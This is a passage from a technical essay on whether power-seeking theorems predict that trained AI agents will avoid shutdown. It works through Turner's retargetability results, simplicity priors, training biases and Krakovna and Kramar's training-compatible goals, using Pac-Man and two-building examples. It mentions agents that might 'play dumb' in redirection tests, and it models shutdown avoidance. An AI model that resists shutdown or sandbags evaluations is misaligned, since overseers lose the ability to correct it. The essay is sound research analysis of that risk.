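A large *n* doesn't always make the count as hard to overturn as it seems, because *k* can grow with *n*. Suppose death has a 90% chance of being Pac-Man's favourite ending and the cherry and apple have 5% each. If a thousand varieties of apple replace the single apple, *n* rises from 2 to 1,001. If the designers work by checking whether Pac-Man dies, he will still die 90% of the time, and the fruits will share the remaining 10%. Death is then about 9,000 times as likely as any particular fruit, so *k* is still nine times *n*. But if the designers' method still makes death only 18 times as likely as each fruit, the chance of death falls from 90% to less than 2%.

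This seems to me the most useful thing to ask about any proposed bias.

A bias that makes shutdown somewhat more likely than each separate alternative has less effect as the number of alternatives grows, but that number doesn't weaken a bias that acts on all the alternatives as a category, as a test for resisting shutdown might.

### When simple goals are likelier

One bias that people often expect is a preference for simple goals. The standard way to model it is to give each parameter a probability proportional to 2 to the power of minus its description length:

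$$P(\theta)=\frac{2^{-L(\theta)}}{Z}$$

Here *L*(θ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of θ, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra bit of length halves the probability. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use a distribution of this form in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* to explain why machine learning works on so many kinds of data, and they argue that neural networks share this bias toward simplicity.

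How much of the count survives this weighting? One way to describe a permuted goal is to describe the original goal, describe the permutation, and add a short instruction to combine them. The shortest description can't be longer than that, so

$$L(\varphi_i\cdot\theta)\;\le\;L(\theta)+L(\varphi_i)+c$$

where *c* is the length of the instruction. A permuted goal is therefore less likely than the original by a factor of at most 2 to the power of *L*(φᵢ) + *c*. Adding up all *n* versions of every A-choosing goal, as in the earlier derivation, gives

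$$P(B)\;\ge\;2^{-c}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n}2^{-L(\varphi_i)}\Bigr)P(A)$$

The sum in brackets can't exceed 1, however large *n* is, because of the Kraft inequality. The inequality applies to any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. These programs are written in such a code so that a computer can tell where each one ends. Short codewords are scarce in this kind of code. If "0" is a codeword, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half the space. A codeword of length *L* uses up a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the space, and these fractions can't add up to more than 1.

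Naming one of *n* alternatives typically takes about log₂ *n* bits. Doubling the number of permuted versions adds a bit to the description of each and so halves its guaranteed probability, leaving the total guaranteed probability unchanged. With 10¹⁸² versions, each takes about 605 bits to name, and the total is no higher than it would be with two. Under this weighting, the argument from permutations cannot guarantee that B is likelier than A, however large *n* is.

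In an online discussion of Turner's results, a reader asked whether a Kolmogorov prior, which gives more weight to reward functions with shorter descriptions, would invalidate them. A co-author of the 2021 paper replied that the numbers would change but the conclusion would be similar, because every reward function that doesn't favour power has *N* versions that do, each at most a small constant more complex. The reader objected that if specifying a version takes *b* bits, each version is less likely by a factor of 2ᵇ. The *N* versions together would then outweigh the original only if *b* were smaller than log₂ *N*, which seemed impossible to the reader.

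The co-author agreed and added a term for the logarithm of *N*, but still thought that power-seeking would be at worst slightly less probable than the alternative. The reader then questioned the constant, because a program that searches for a suitable permutation needs a description of the environment to test candidates against. Even for a very simple environment, that description would take well over 100 bits, which would weaken the guarantee by a factor of more than 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The co-author then retracted the original claim, but still thought that similar results probably hold in practice, though with a weaker case for them than before.

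Turner had to correct a related theorem. According to the original version, under a simplicity-weighted distribution, the probability of power-seeking reward functions is at least some fixed fraction of the probability of the others, and the fraction is the same in every environment. The proof had left out the length of the environment's description. Once that length is included, the guaranteed fraction shrinks as environments become more complex. How much this matters depends on the relabelling. Swapping two of Pac-Man's endings only requires naming the two endings, whereas a permutation that rearranges thousands of states to map one part of a world onto another could require a very long description.

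All of this limits what the proof guarantees, not the true odds. As Turner pointed out, the proof covers only one way of arriving at a B-choosing goal, which is to write down an A-choosing goal and permute it. But wanting the cherry can be described directly, rather than as "wanting to die, with death and the cherry swapped." The direct description is about as short as the description of wanting to die, so the real weight ratio between the two may be close to 1.

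To see how far the guarantee and the odds can differ, suppose that a goal consists of a single favourite outcome, that shutdown has a five-bit name, and that the names of the other outcomes fill up the rest of the code. Shutdown then has a probability of 1/32 however many other outcomes there are, since they share the remaining 31/32. With a million other outcomes, the average weight ratio is about 32,000, and B is likelier than A by 31 to one. The count suggests a million to one, but 31 to one is still a comfortable margin for B. If shutdown had a one-bit name, the odds would be even.

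So the answer depends on how briefly the description language can express shutdown compared with everything else taken together. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't settle this, because it depends on the choice of programming language, and Turner acknowledged that some languages might make it especially easy to express goals that don't favour power.

Turner also argued, on different grounds, that simplicity makes little difference. If utility can depend on the agent's actions, then for any action at any moment there is a short goal that rewards taking it, so simple goals exist for every course of behaviour. That seems right, but in this setting *n* is 1 and the count favours neither action to begin with. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that simplicity strongly favours shutdown, but not a reason to think that a large *n* survives the weighting.

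### A parallel in the no-free-lunch theorems

Machine-learning researchers have had a similar debate about the no-free-lunch theorems. In the version for search, an algorithm looks for good values of an unknown function by trying one point after another. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) states the theorem that all algorithms that never revisit a point perform equally well over a set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that every relabelling of a function in the set is also in the set. The result also assumes a uniform distribution, at least within each block of relabelled functions, and the same assumption turns an orbit count into a probability.

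*Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) points out that even a searcher who knows how many untested points have each value can't predict which points have which, because every arrangement of the remaining values is equally likely. Similarly, in supervised learning, every learner gets 50% of the unseen examples right when averaged over all possible ways of sorting examples into two classes.

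Learning algorithms do better than this in practice, and the usual explanation is that real problems aren't distributed so evenly. Goldblum and colleagues argue this using compression. Under a uniform distribution, at most one string of bits in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, so nearly all the problems that the theorem averages over are noise. Real datasets have more structure. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on tabular and image datasets and used the networks to compress the labels. For most of the tabular datasets, this took far less space than listing the labels. For the image datasets, they could reject the hypothesis that the labels were uniformly random with extremely high confidence.

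A critic of retargetability arguments can make the same complaint about orbits. A permutation-invariant distribution makes a tidy goal no more likely than any scrambled version of it, and we have no more reason to expect this of goals than of image labels. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) recommends replacing the uniform distribution in learning theory with one based on Kolmogorov complexity, and Turner's reader proposed the same replacement for goals.

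A weaker argument that symmetry fails in practice is that few sets of functions are closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, prove that the share of possible sets that are closed is negligible. With two possible values, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed for three points, and 31 of 65,535 for four points. But this is also a counting argument that treats all sets of functions alike. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* states that the conclusion holds with probability close to one if the set is chosen uniformly, and nobody chooses research problems that way. Igel and Toussaint's separate claim, that the problems people care about have structure which relabelling would destroy, is more persuasive.

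Unlike no-free-lunch theorems, retargetability results tolerate some asymmetry. The equality in a no-free-lunch theorem is exact, so it fails if even one relabelled function is missing from the set. Retargetability requires only that the *n* chosen versions of each A-choosing parameter are available. If we delete the row (0, 5, 10) from Pac-Man's table, the table is no longer closed under permutation, but swapping death with the cherry still turns both death rows into survival rows. *n* falls from 2 to 1, and three of the five remaining rows still favour survival. Any difference in probability between relabelled functions can also break the equality in a no-free-lunch theorem, whereas a retargetability forecast holds for every weight ratio below *n*.

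A critic also has to show more to escape the retargetability conclusion than to escape a no-free-lunch theorem. For the theorem, it's enough that problems have some structure an algorithm can exploit. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes the gain as a possible "Free Appetizer", not a free lunch. The retargetability conclusion can be escaped only if the structure favours A in particular, and by more than *n*. Evidence that real data is compressible doesn't establish this, because a preference for short descriptions makes shutdown likelier only if the goals that favour shutdown are the ones with short descriptions.

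## Do learning algorithms treat relabelled goals alike?

The last section considered bias that makes some parameters more likely than others. A learning algorithm, such as DQN, can also respond better to some parameters than to others. A developer who rewards Pac-Man for dying might reliably get an agent that dies, while one who rewards him for reaching the cherry might get an agent that still runs into the ghost. This can happen even though the two reward functions are relabelled versions of each other.

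### Turner's training criterion

Turner proposed a criterion for training processes. Let θ be the reward function that developers use in training, and let *p*(X | θ) be the probability that the trained agent ends up in a set of outcomes X. This probability covers all the luck of training, such as the random starting weights and the actions the agent happened to try. B must contain *n* separate copies of A, and each copy comes from a swap φᵢ that exchanges A's outcomes with some of B's. The criterion is that for every θ and every *i*,

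$$p(A\mid\theta)\;\le\;p(\varphi_i\cdot A\mid\varphi_i\cdot\theta)$$

In words, after the rewards are swapped, the copy of A inside B must be at least as likely as A was before. If the set of reward functions also contains every relabelling of its members, Turner concludes that those making B more likely than A outnumber those making A more likely than B by a factor of *n*.

This is a weak inequality, so training doesn't have to treat relabelled goals exactly alike. Suppose Pac-Man dies 70% of the time when death has the top reward, but reaches the cherry 95% of the time when the cherry has it. Training is clearly biased towards the cherry, but the inequality still holds because 95 is more than 70. Only a bias towards A can violate the criterion, so an algorithm can favour B's outcomes to any degree.

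Turner's criterion is also stricter than the retargetability theorem requires, so a training process can fail it and still be retargetable. Suppose Pac-Man dies 99% of the time when death has the top reward and reaches the cherry 90% of the time when the cherry has it. This fails the criterion, but swapping the rewards still turns a reward function that favours death into one that favours survival, which is all the theorem needs.

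In return for the extra strictness, we get a result about probabilities instead of numbers of reward functions. The bound below is a short calculation from the criterion, not a theorem of Turner's. Let each copy of A fall short by a factor of up to *m*, so that *p*(A | θ) is at most *m* times *p*(φᵢ·A | φᵢ·θ). As in the last section, let *k* be the weight ratio, so that no reward function is more than *k* times as likely as its relabelled versions. P(A) and P(B) are now the overall probabilities that the trained agent ends up in A and in B. The copies are separate parts of B, so their probabilities add up:

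$$P(B)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\theta}P(\varphi_i\cdot\theta)\,p(\varphi_i\cdot A\mid\varphi_i\cdot\theta)\;\ge\;\frac{n}{k\,m}\,P(A)$$

The first step works because relabelling every reward function by φᵢ only changes the order in which we add them up. When *k* and *m* are both 1, the agent is at least *n* times as likely to end up in B as in A. This rules out the case in which most reward functions favour survival by only 51% to 49%.

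The two biases multiply. In Pac-Man, where *n* is 2, suppose designers choose death-favouring rewards 1.5 times as often as their relabelled versions, and training is 1.5 times as good at producing an agent that dies as one that reaches a fruit. Either bias alone would leave survival more likely. Together they come to 2.25, which is more than 2, so survival is no longer guaranteed to be more likely.

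Turner points out that researchers can test the criterion in simulation, although they can't try every reward function. For example, if training teaches a simulated robot to move along one axis, they can reward movement along the other axis instead and see whether the robot learns to move that way. If training can't be redirected between reasonable objectives, then retargetability at the level of training isn't what causes power-seeking. He adds that trained agents could "play dumb" and pretend not to be redirectable, but only if they already understand the test.

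### A trillion actions

Turner's worked example has three actions, which lead to candy, chocolate and a hug. The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate of how much reward each action will bring. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking at random. Over 100 steps, the chance that it never tries the one rewarded action is

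$$\tfrac{2}{3}\left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{99}$$

With ε at 10%, this is about 0.4%. If the reward moves to a different action, the agent's choice moves too and this number stays the same, so the criterion holds exactly. If each outcome is equally likely to be the rewarded one, training on a reward for a single outcome is twice as likely to produce an agent that seeks one of the two sweets (B) as one that seeks the hug (A).

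Turner then supposes that there are a trillion actions. Two lead right, to the chocolate. Half of the others lead up to the candy and half lead down to the hug. Even if all 100 steps were random, the agent would have about one chance in five billion of trying the chocolate, so it will almost never learn to go right, whatever the reward.

There are again six ways to assign three different rewards. The agent never finds the chocolate, so it picks the better of the candy and the hug, which is the hug in three cases and the candy in the other three. The sweets' two-to-one majority has become a tie, even though they are still two of the three outcomes, because only one of the two swaps still works.

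If A is instead the chocolate, and B is the candy and the hug, the agent ends up in B in all six cases. The criterion holds easily because A was already almost impossible. So the same asymmetry destroys the majority if the neglected outcome is in B, but strengthens it if that outcome is in A. A critic therefore needs to show which goals an algorithm neglects, as well as that it treats some goals differently.

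Q-learning itself isn't biased toward candy over chocolate here, because the table handles every action the same way. The asymmetry comes from how many actions lead to each outcome. An algorithm can therefore be unbiased between labels and still produce one outcome more often than another because of its environment.

### Which biases fade with training?

With unlimited training, Q-learning on a finite problem finds the optimal policy, and the bias against chocolate disappears. But the agent needs about 350 billion random tries to have an even chance of finding one of the two chocolate actions, so a bias that unlimited training would remove can last longer than any realistic training run.

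Turner and Tadepalli expect something similar for other methods. They conjecture that a procedure that converges to one that mostly picks B will, under mild conditions, mostly pick B after some finite time. For example, value iteration (a method that repeatedly improves a table of how good each state is) can start from random numbers, and those numbers stop mattering as it runs.

But even unlimited training removes a bias only where the rewards differ. Suppose candy, chocolate and the hug all earn the same reward. After trying all trillion actions, the agent has a trillion equal entries in its table, and if it breaks ties at random, it will pick chocolate with probability two in a trillion. The agent has nothing left to learn, so more training won't change whatever bias decides between equally rewarded outcomes.

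It's also unclear how much of this applies to neural networks. In an online exchange with Turner, a critic pointed out that the convergence proofs are for tabular methods, and that almost none of the interesting ones carry over to networks. The critic argued that a highly intelligent agent that can plan but has no goals yet would probably learn to seek power if trained on a random reward function, but that a randomly initialised network trained the same way would probably get stuck on some crude strategy and never develop anything like a goal. Turner agreed that the path training takes is important, as well as where it would end.

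This matters because the crude strategy often doesn't keep options open. In Pac-Man, an agent that presses buttons at random keeps running into a wall until a ghost eats it, whereas an agent that picks an ending at random and then plays competently usually keeps Pac-Man alive, because most endings come late in the game. Poorly trained agents behave more like the one pressing buttons at random, so weak training is biased towards A regardless of what was rewarded.

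The argument also depends on what is relabelled. Turner and Tadepalli prove that a simple learner choosing the opening move in Montezuma's Revenge is four-fold retargetable away from "down", since there are four other moves. Suppose the agent will die unless it goes down. An agent rewarded for its opening move will usually go another way and die, whereas one rewarded for where it ends up much later will usually go down, because most of those rewards require it to survive. Training that is symmetric between actions can therefore make an agent less likely to preserve its options.

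Turner thinks arguments about training need less symmetry than arguments about optimal behaviour in some respects. If an environment is symmetric for the first 50 steps and training never goes past them, later asymmetries can't affect the result. Rare accidents that the agent never meets in training can't affect it either. He also thinks exact symmetry can't be what makes agents want to survive, since adding a little irregular noise to a world would hardly make them stop. That seems right, and the bound above roughly explains why, because a slightly uneven response only makes *m* slightly larger than 1.

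### Does better training make agents easier to redirect?

Montezuma's Revenge is the main example Turner and Tadepalli use to connect retargetability with capability. Their reward adds up fixed values for keys, swords, torches and amulets. From published tests in which DQN scored zero, they inferred that it never leaves the first room under any such reward, but they didn't run this experiment themselves. An agent that scores zero never picked up even the key in the first room, so the item values never affected its training.

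A perfect planner's choice would depend on the value assigned to each item. The key is the only item in the first room, while an agent that leaves can end up with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. The key's value can be swapped with that of any of these three items, so Turner and Tadepalli get a guaranteed ratio of three to one in favour of leaving when all four values are positive.

Their intermediate case is an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. If it stays put, it can finish with a key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. They argue that it would stay only if the key were worth more than the sword, and that swapping the two values would then make it leave. But with positive values, a sword and a key together are always worth more than a key alone. An agent that could reliably collect both would therefore leave under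 all these reward functions, even without a swap. It would leave mostly because more items mean more reward, so the example is closer to Tarsney's result about extra options than to an argument from symmetry.

Turner and Tadepalli exclude one reward function from their analysis of learning algorithms, the one that gives every item a value of zero. Relabelling the four items leaves this function unchanged, so its orbit has only one member and no swap can redirect the agent. They say that inductive bias then keeps the trained agent in the first room. The exception is mathematically small, but it shows that when no item is rewarded, the algorithm's own tendencies determine what the agent does.

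The Go-Explore algorithm, at the other extreme, did solve the game. It records promising places it has reached and returns to them before exploring further. Turner and Tadepalli say that it is "probably good" at exploring under item-based rewards and so should be even easier to redirect. They conjecture from this contrast with DQN that more capable algorithms are easier to redirect.

Turner gives a version of this that researchers could test in the video game Minecraft, where the map is divided into chunks. Suppose we reward agents for ending up in different chunks. Weak agents will mill about near the start, whichever chunk we reward. Stronger ones should quickly tame a horse and head for the Nether, a region where one block of travel counts for eight on the main map, since this gets them to most chunks faster. (He notes that the theorems don't technically cover Minecraft yet.)

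Better exploration should reduce *m* for the kind of bias DQN has, though not necessarily for biases in what a network learns easily. The evidence for a general trend comes from one game and two algorithms, and Turner and Tadepalli didn't measure how redirectable either algorithm was.

An agent can also be capable without being easy to redirect by reward. Turner's example is imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy demonstrations. The method doesn't assign values to outcomes, so there are none to swap, and an agent that copies ordinary human behaviour inherits a bias towards it. The drawback, he notes, is that it can be hard to get even a perfect imitator to do a backflip if you can't do one yourself.

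### When relabelling carries through a neural network

If you swap two hidden units in the same layer of a neural network, along with all their connections, the network computes the same function. A layer of 40 units can be rearranged in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways. This well-known symmetry is easy to confuse with the one we need, which relates reward functions in an orbit that lead to different agents. Rearranging hidden units never changes the network's behaviour, so it can't redirect the network from A to B.

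The relevant symmetry is in what the network sees. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, define it for supervised learning, where an algorithm 𝒜 learns from inputs *xⱼ* with labels *yⱼ*. The algorithm is equivariant under a group of transformations if, for every transformation *g* in the group and every dataset,

$$\mathcal{A}\bigl(\{(g(x_j),y_j)\}\bigr)(g(x))=\mathcal{A}\bigl(\{(x_j,y_j)\}\bigr)(x)$$

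If the pixels of every image are scrambled in the same way, in both training and testing, an equivariant algorithm will make the same predictions as before. When training involves randomness, the predictions need only have the same probabilities with and without the scrambling.

In a fully connected network, every input feeds into every unit of the first layer. Li and colleagues show that whether training such a network is equivariant depends on the optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights) and the first layer's starting weights.

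| Optimiser | Starting weights in the first layer | Transformations that carry through |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | Independent draws from a bell curve | Rotations and permutations of the inputs |
| Adam or AdaGrad | Independent draws from the same distribution | Permutations of the inputs |
| Newton's method | All zero | Any invertible linear transformation |

The proof is easiest to follow for linear regression. Suppose two people fit the same data by gradient descent, but the second has rotated all the inputs. If the second person also rotates the starting weights, each of their steps is a rotated version of the first person's, so their predictions still agree after any number of steps. And if the starting weights come from a bell curve that looks the same in every direction, rotating them doesn't change their distribution. For a deep network, the same argument applies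 to each unit in the first layer.

To see how this bears on retargetability, write T(M, θ) for the behaviour that results from training in environment M with reward function θ. Equivariant training here means that if we relabel everything in the environment along with the rewards, we get the same behaviour with the labels changed:

$$T(\varphi\cdot M,\varphi\cdot\theta)=\varphi\cdot T(M,\theta)$$

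But Turner's swap changes only the rewards. Equivariance implies his criterion only if relabelling leaves the environment unchanged, so that φ·M = M. Then T(M, φ·θ) = φ·T(M, θ), and the copy of A is exactly as likely after the swap as A was before.

The learning algorithm must be equivariant and the environment must be symmetric, and either requirement can fail without the other. With three actions, Q-learning meets both. With a trillion actions, Q-learning is still equivariant, but the environment isn't symmetric, because different numbers of actions lead to candy and chocolate. Montezuma's Revenge isn't symmetric either, since the agent starts in the first room and has to work to reach the others. Li and colleagues' result covers only the learning algorithm, and only when the inputs are relabelled. If the relabelling also changes the agent's actions, the network's outputs need the same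 symmetry.

Convolutional networks, designed for images, aren't equivariant under arbitrary permutations. They slide the same small filter across an image, so it matters which pixels are neighbours. This is a large part of why they work. Li and colleagues give the example of a one-dimensional image with *d* pixels, two of which are white. The task is to tell whether the white pixels are next to each other or have one pixel between them. Any permutation-equivariant algorithm needs at least *d*/10 examples to get its average error down to a quarter, because it can't tell which pixels are neighbours until it has seen them together. A convolutional network that fits its training data needs only a handful, however large the image is. With 1,000 pixels, a permutation-equivariant algorithm needs at least 100 examples to reach that error rate, while nine examples give the convolutional network a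 99% chance of making no errors.

They also tested how well networks could detect whether the first colour channel of a small photograph was stronger than the second. Convolutional networks consistently did better than fully connected ones. An algorithm that treats all relabellings alike has to learn all of them at once, so people who want efficient learning have a good reason to break the symmetry.

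Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset, also breaks the symmetry. This is an inference from the table, where gradient descent, Adam and AdaGrad all need random starting weights in the first layer. Before training, a language model has a list of random numbers for each word, and nothing distinguishes "shutdown" from "cherry". If you swapped those two words throughout the training text, you would expect the same model with the two words swapped. After training on ordinary text, the numbers for "shutdown" reflect what people write about shutdown. A developer who then trains the model with rewards, and swaps the rewards for the two words, no longer starts from a symmetric position.

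None of this shows that *m* is large, or even that the bias favours A. A convolutional network's bias towards neighbouring pixels has no obvious connection with shutdown. Equivariance would guarantee that *m* is 1, but we don't have that guarantee for most systems people use.

### How strongly do networks prefer simple functions?

Even a fully equivariant network can be strongly biased towards some functions over others. The classic measurement is by Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output, with about 2,000 weights in total. There are 128 possible input combinations and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), and they checked that the network could express almost all of them.

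They measured the bias without training this network. They drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, some came up many times, and all the common ones were simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten the list of each one's 128 outputs.

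Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which the function ranked *r* has a probability proportional to 1/*r*:

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})}$$

This gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. If the law holds for every function, the least likely function is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely than the most common. Most of that range is extrapolated, since ten billion samples can cover only about the top ten orders of magnitude.

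The figure of 39 orders of magnitude, a weight ratio of about 128 bits, compares one function with one other function, so a large enough number of low-probability functions can offset it. Under the same law, functions ranked between one and ten have roughly the same total probability as those ranked between a million and ten million, because the lower-ranked functions are more numerous in proportion to their rarity. The top 2⁶⁴ functions (about 18 billion billion) together have about half of the total probability.

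That is still far from treating all functions as equally likely, which would give the top 2⁶⁴ a share of only one in 18 billion billion. But the totals can be fairly even, as with the simplicity weighting in the last section, so random networks needn't always compute something simple.

The experiment also shows that equivariance provides little of the relevant symmetry. The function that copies the first of the seven input bits outputs yes on 64 of the 128 possible input strings. If we could freely relabel those strings, the function's orbit would contain every function that outputs yes exactly 64 times, about 2.4 × 10³⁷ of them. Equivariance only covers the 5,040 ways of reordering the seven bits. It makes "copy the first bit" exactly as likely as "copy the second bit", but not as likely as the scrambled functions in the orbit, nearly all of which are far rarer. So the distribution is very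 far from permutation-invariant over that orbit, even though the network treats its input bits alike.

To check larger networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network and looked at how it labelled 1,000 images. The most frequent labellings were again the simpler ones. They also trained the small network on targets of varying complexity, and it made more errors on the more complex ones. To connect random weights with training in general, they made what they called an informal assumption that the usual training method picks roughly evenly among the weights that fit the data. They cited evidence that several different training methods generalise about equally well, which suggests that much of the bias comes from the network and not from the method.

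This is good evidence against treating all functions in an orbit as equally likely. It bears much less directly on power-seeking, because a function from seven bits to yes or no isn't a goal, and the experiment doesn't show whether networks that favour shutdown compute simpler functions than networks that avoid it.

### If reward isn't the goal

All of this takes the reward function as the parameter. Turner has come to doubt how his own papers used it. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli admit to using "reward function" loosely, as if it described a trained agent's goals. The reward signal changes the network's weights during training. This affects how the network generalises, but doesn't ensure that it will try to get reward in new situations.

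Turner has since said that the 2021 paper very strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as what the agent optimises, and that the 2022 paper makes it less. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He later wrote that he had been very wrong to disagree with his critic about this, and that the error had made his work much less useful. The critic had also argued that the goals agents might learn are very different from the reward functions developers might write. For example, networks might be good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to plan for outcomes. Agents could then do well on almost any reward function without ever wanting power.

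The theorem still holds, because it never assumed that agents want reward. Its count over reward functions is valid if changing the reward function redirects a trained agent from A to B, for whatever reason. But this redirection seemed plausible because we expected an agent rewarded for cherries to go and get cherries. Without that expectation, we need experiments or a theory of how networks generalise to show that swapping rewards swaps the behaviour.

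Alternatively, we could take θ to be the goal the agent ends up with. Turner still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for agents that plan using their own utility function. The first condition is then easy to meet, since any agent that chooses by expected utility responds to a relabelled utility function in the matching way. But developers don't set this parameter directly, and we can't count goals by counting reward functions. Training might turn all six of Pac-Man's reward functions into the same liking for fruit, or turn one of them into several different goals, depending on the initial weights. The forecast would then need equal weighting among the goals that training produces, including those that fit the rewards equally well.

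## How much symmetry remains after training on particular data?

An agent's training rewards don't directly constrain how it values states it never visited. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use this fact to rebuild the retargetability argument. They accept that a trained agent's goals are not drawn at random from all possible goals, since training shapes them to reflect what developers want. So they count only the goals that fit the training, and relabel only the values that training left open. Their parameter θ is the goal the agent ends up with, which may differ from the reward function the developers used.

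### Goals that fit the training

Call the states the agent visited in training *S*_train. The training-compatible goals are the ones under which everything the trained agent does in those states is optimal:

$$G_T=\{\theta:\ \text{for every } s\in S_{\text{train}},\ \text{the agent's action in } s \text{ is optimal under } \theta\}$$

In the video game CoinRun, for instance, an agent runs past obstacles to a coin at the right end of the level. The coin is always there during training, so getting the coin and reaching the end are both training-compatible goals.

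Now put the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. Krakovna and Kramar argue that it will probably not shut down, given six assumptions:

1. The agent learns a goal that a reward function can represent, and acts optimally for it.
2. Training picks this goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible goals.
3. The world has finitely many states and actions.
4. No state has a negative reward.
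5. The agent gives enough weight to later rewards (its discount factor γ is high).
6. The agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.

In their model, shutting down leads with certainty to a final state that the agent has never seen, and the agent collects that state's reward once. A *recurrent* state is one the agent can keep returning to with certainty, such as a room it can stay in. Write *V* for the expected number of visits to a recurrent state, with later visits discounted:

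$$V=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s_{\text{rec}})\right]$$

If the agent enters a room on its first step and never leaves, *V* is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Let *n* be the number of recurrent states reachable from the new state with *V* greater than 1. The theorem implies that at least *n*/(*n*+1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. As γ approaches 1, *V* grows without limit, so eventually every reachable recurrent state counts towards *n*.

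The proof shows that the three conditions for *n*-fold retargetability hold. If the agent shuts down under a compatible goal, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any one of the *n* recurrent states makes it stay on. Before the swap, shutdown's reward was larger than the recurrent state's by a factor of at least *V*. After the swap, the agent can collect the larger reward *V* times by staying on, or the smaller one once by shutting down.

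The swap changes only the values of unseen states, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal still fits the training. Each of the *n* swaps moves shutdown's large reward to a different recurrent state, so no two swaps produce the same goal. The rest of the argument follows from Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem.

### Two buildings

Suppose developers train an agent in a building with a green room and a red room, and it learns to stay in the green one. They then move it to a second building, which contains a library, a garden and an off switch. Every compatible goal must value the green room above the red one, but training has fixed nothing about the second building. Let the three open values be 60, 3 and 1 in some order, and let γ be 0.9, so staying in a room earns ten times its value. (The figures leave out a one-step delay that affects every option equally.)

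| Off | Library | Garden | Shutting down earns | Best room earns | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 1 | 60 | 30 | shuts down |
| 60 | 1 | 3 | 60 | 30 | shuts down |
| 3 | 60 | 1 | 3 | 600 | stays on |
| 1 | 60 | 3 | 1 | 600 | stays on |
| 3 | 1 | 60 | 3 | 600 | stays on |
| 1 | 3 | 60 | 1 | 600 | stays on |

The agent stays on in four of the six cases, which is exactly the bound for *n* = 2. The values of the green and red rooms make no difference.

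Besides the relabelling, the modelling choice to reward shutdown only once also makes shutdown less likely here. If we replace 60 with 20, the agent stays on in all six cases, because the off switch has to be worth ten times as much as the better room. If the three values are independent draws between 0 and 1, the agent shuts down one time in 300. In the 2021 model of Turner and colleagues, a shut-down agent stays in its final state and keeps collecting that state's reward, so with the same draws it would shut down one time in three. Rewarding shutdown only once accounts for the whole difference between 1/300 and 1/3.

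The assumption about negative rewards matters for the same reason. If the three values are −60, −3 and −1, the agent gets a negative reward for every step in a room, but only one for shutting down. It then shuts down in four cases out of six, and stays on only when the off switch has the value −60. We can't tell from training in the first building whether the agent's values for the second are positive or negative, so the assumption is a further claim about what agents learn.

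The step that keeps swapped goals compatible also has a gap. It works if the agent could never have walked from the first building to the second, but it can fail if a corridor connects them. Suppose the agent values the green room at 8, so staying there earns 80. An agent that valued the off switch at 60 would still have stayed in the green room during training, but one that valued the library at 60 would have left to collect about 600. The training behaviour rules out that second goal, so the swapped goal is outside the compatible set and the theorem no longer applies. When an agent can reach other options during training, the ones it passes up are evidence about what it doesn't want. CoinRun avoids the problem because the agent can't move from a level with the coin at the end to one with the coin somewhere else.

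### Does any bias break the count again?

The uniform draw is the assumption that has drawn the most criticism. In a 2023 comment on *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, a forum post by markov (2023), a user named CarolusRenniusVitellius thought that a random draw was a more reasonable model of how agents generalise than of how developers choose rewards. But the commenter objected that the theorem "doesn't go through" once training favours some compatible goals over others. Putting a probability distribution over ways of generalising might repair the theorem, but that distribution would just describe the same inductive bias in training.

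The commenter also distrusted any argument that depends on counting states. Adding a few atoms to a room vastly increases its number of possible states, but nobody would expect a trained agent to prefer the room for that reason. A network with a fixed number of weights can't assign values to all those states independently, so the set of possible goals may not grow with the number of states as the theorem requires.

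Elstner replied that the argument only needs some inputs the agent hasn't seen. If the goal is a convolutional network that scores images, some images will always be unseen, since nobody trains on every combination of pixels. The commenter agreed that a similar theorem might hold for such networks, but again raised the inductive bias.

Elstner is right that there will always be unseen inputs. They leave room for relabelled goals but don't make those goals likely. For example, a goal that scores one unseen photograph of a coin at 60 and another, taken from a slightly different angle, at 1 may fit the training data perfectly. But a convolutional network with that goal would have to treat nearly identical images very differently, and hardly any training run would produce such a network. Random networks' bias toward simple functions, covered in the last section, is another reason to expect this.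 So Elstner's reply supports the theorem's second condition, that relabelled goals exist, but gives no further support for the uniform draw.

The objection is too strong as stated, because a bias overturns the count only if it pushes the weight ratio *k* above *n*. With a million recurrent states, a tenfold preference for each shutdown-favouring goal over its versions would change little. But if a network values the library, the garden and every other room by what they have in common, whatever it learns about one room applies to all of them, and *k* can grow along with *n*. We have to look at trained networks to see which happens.

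### Agents that ran past the coin

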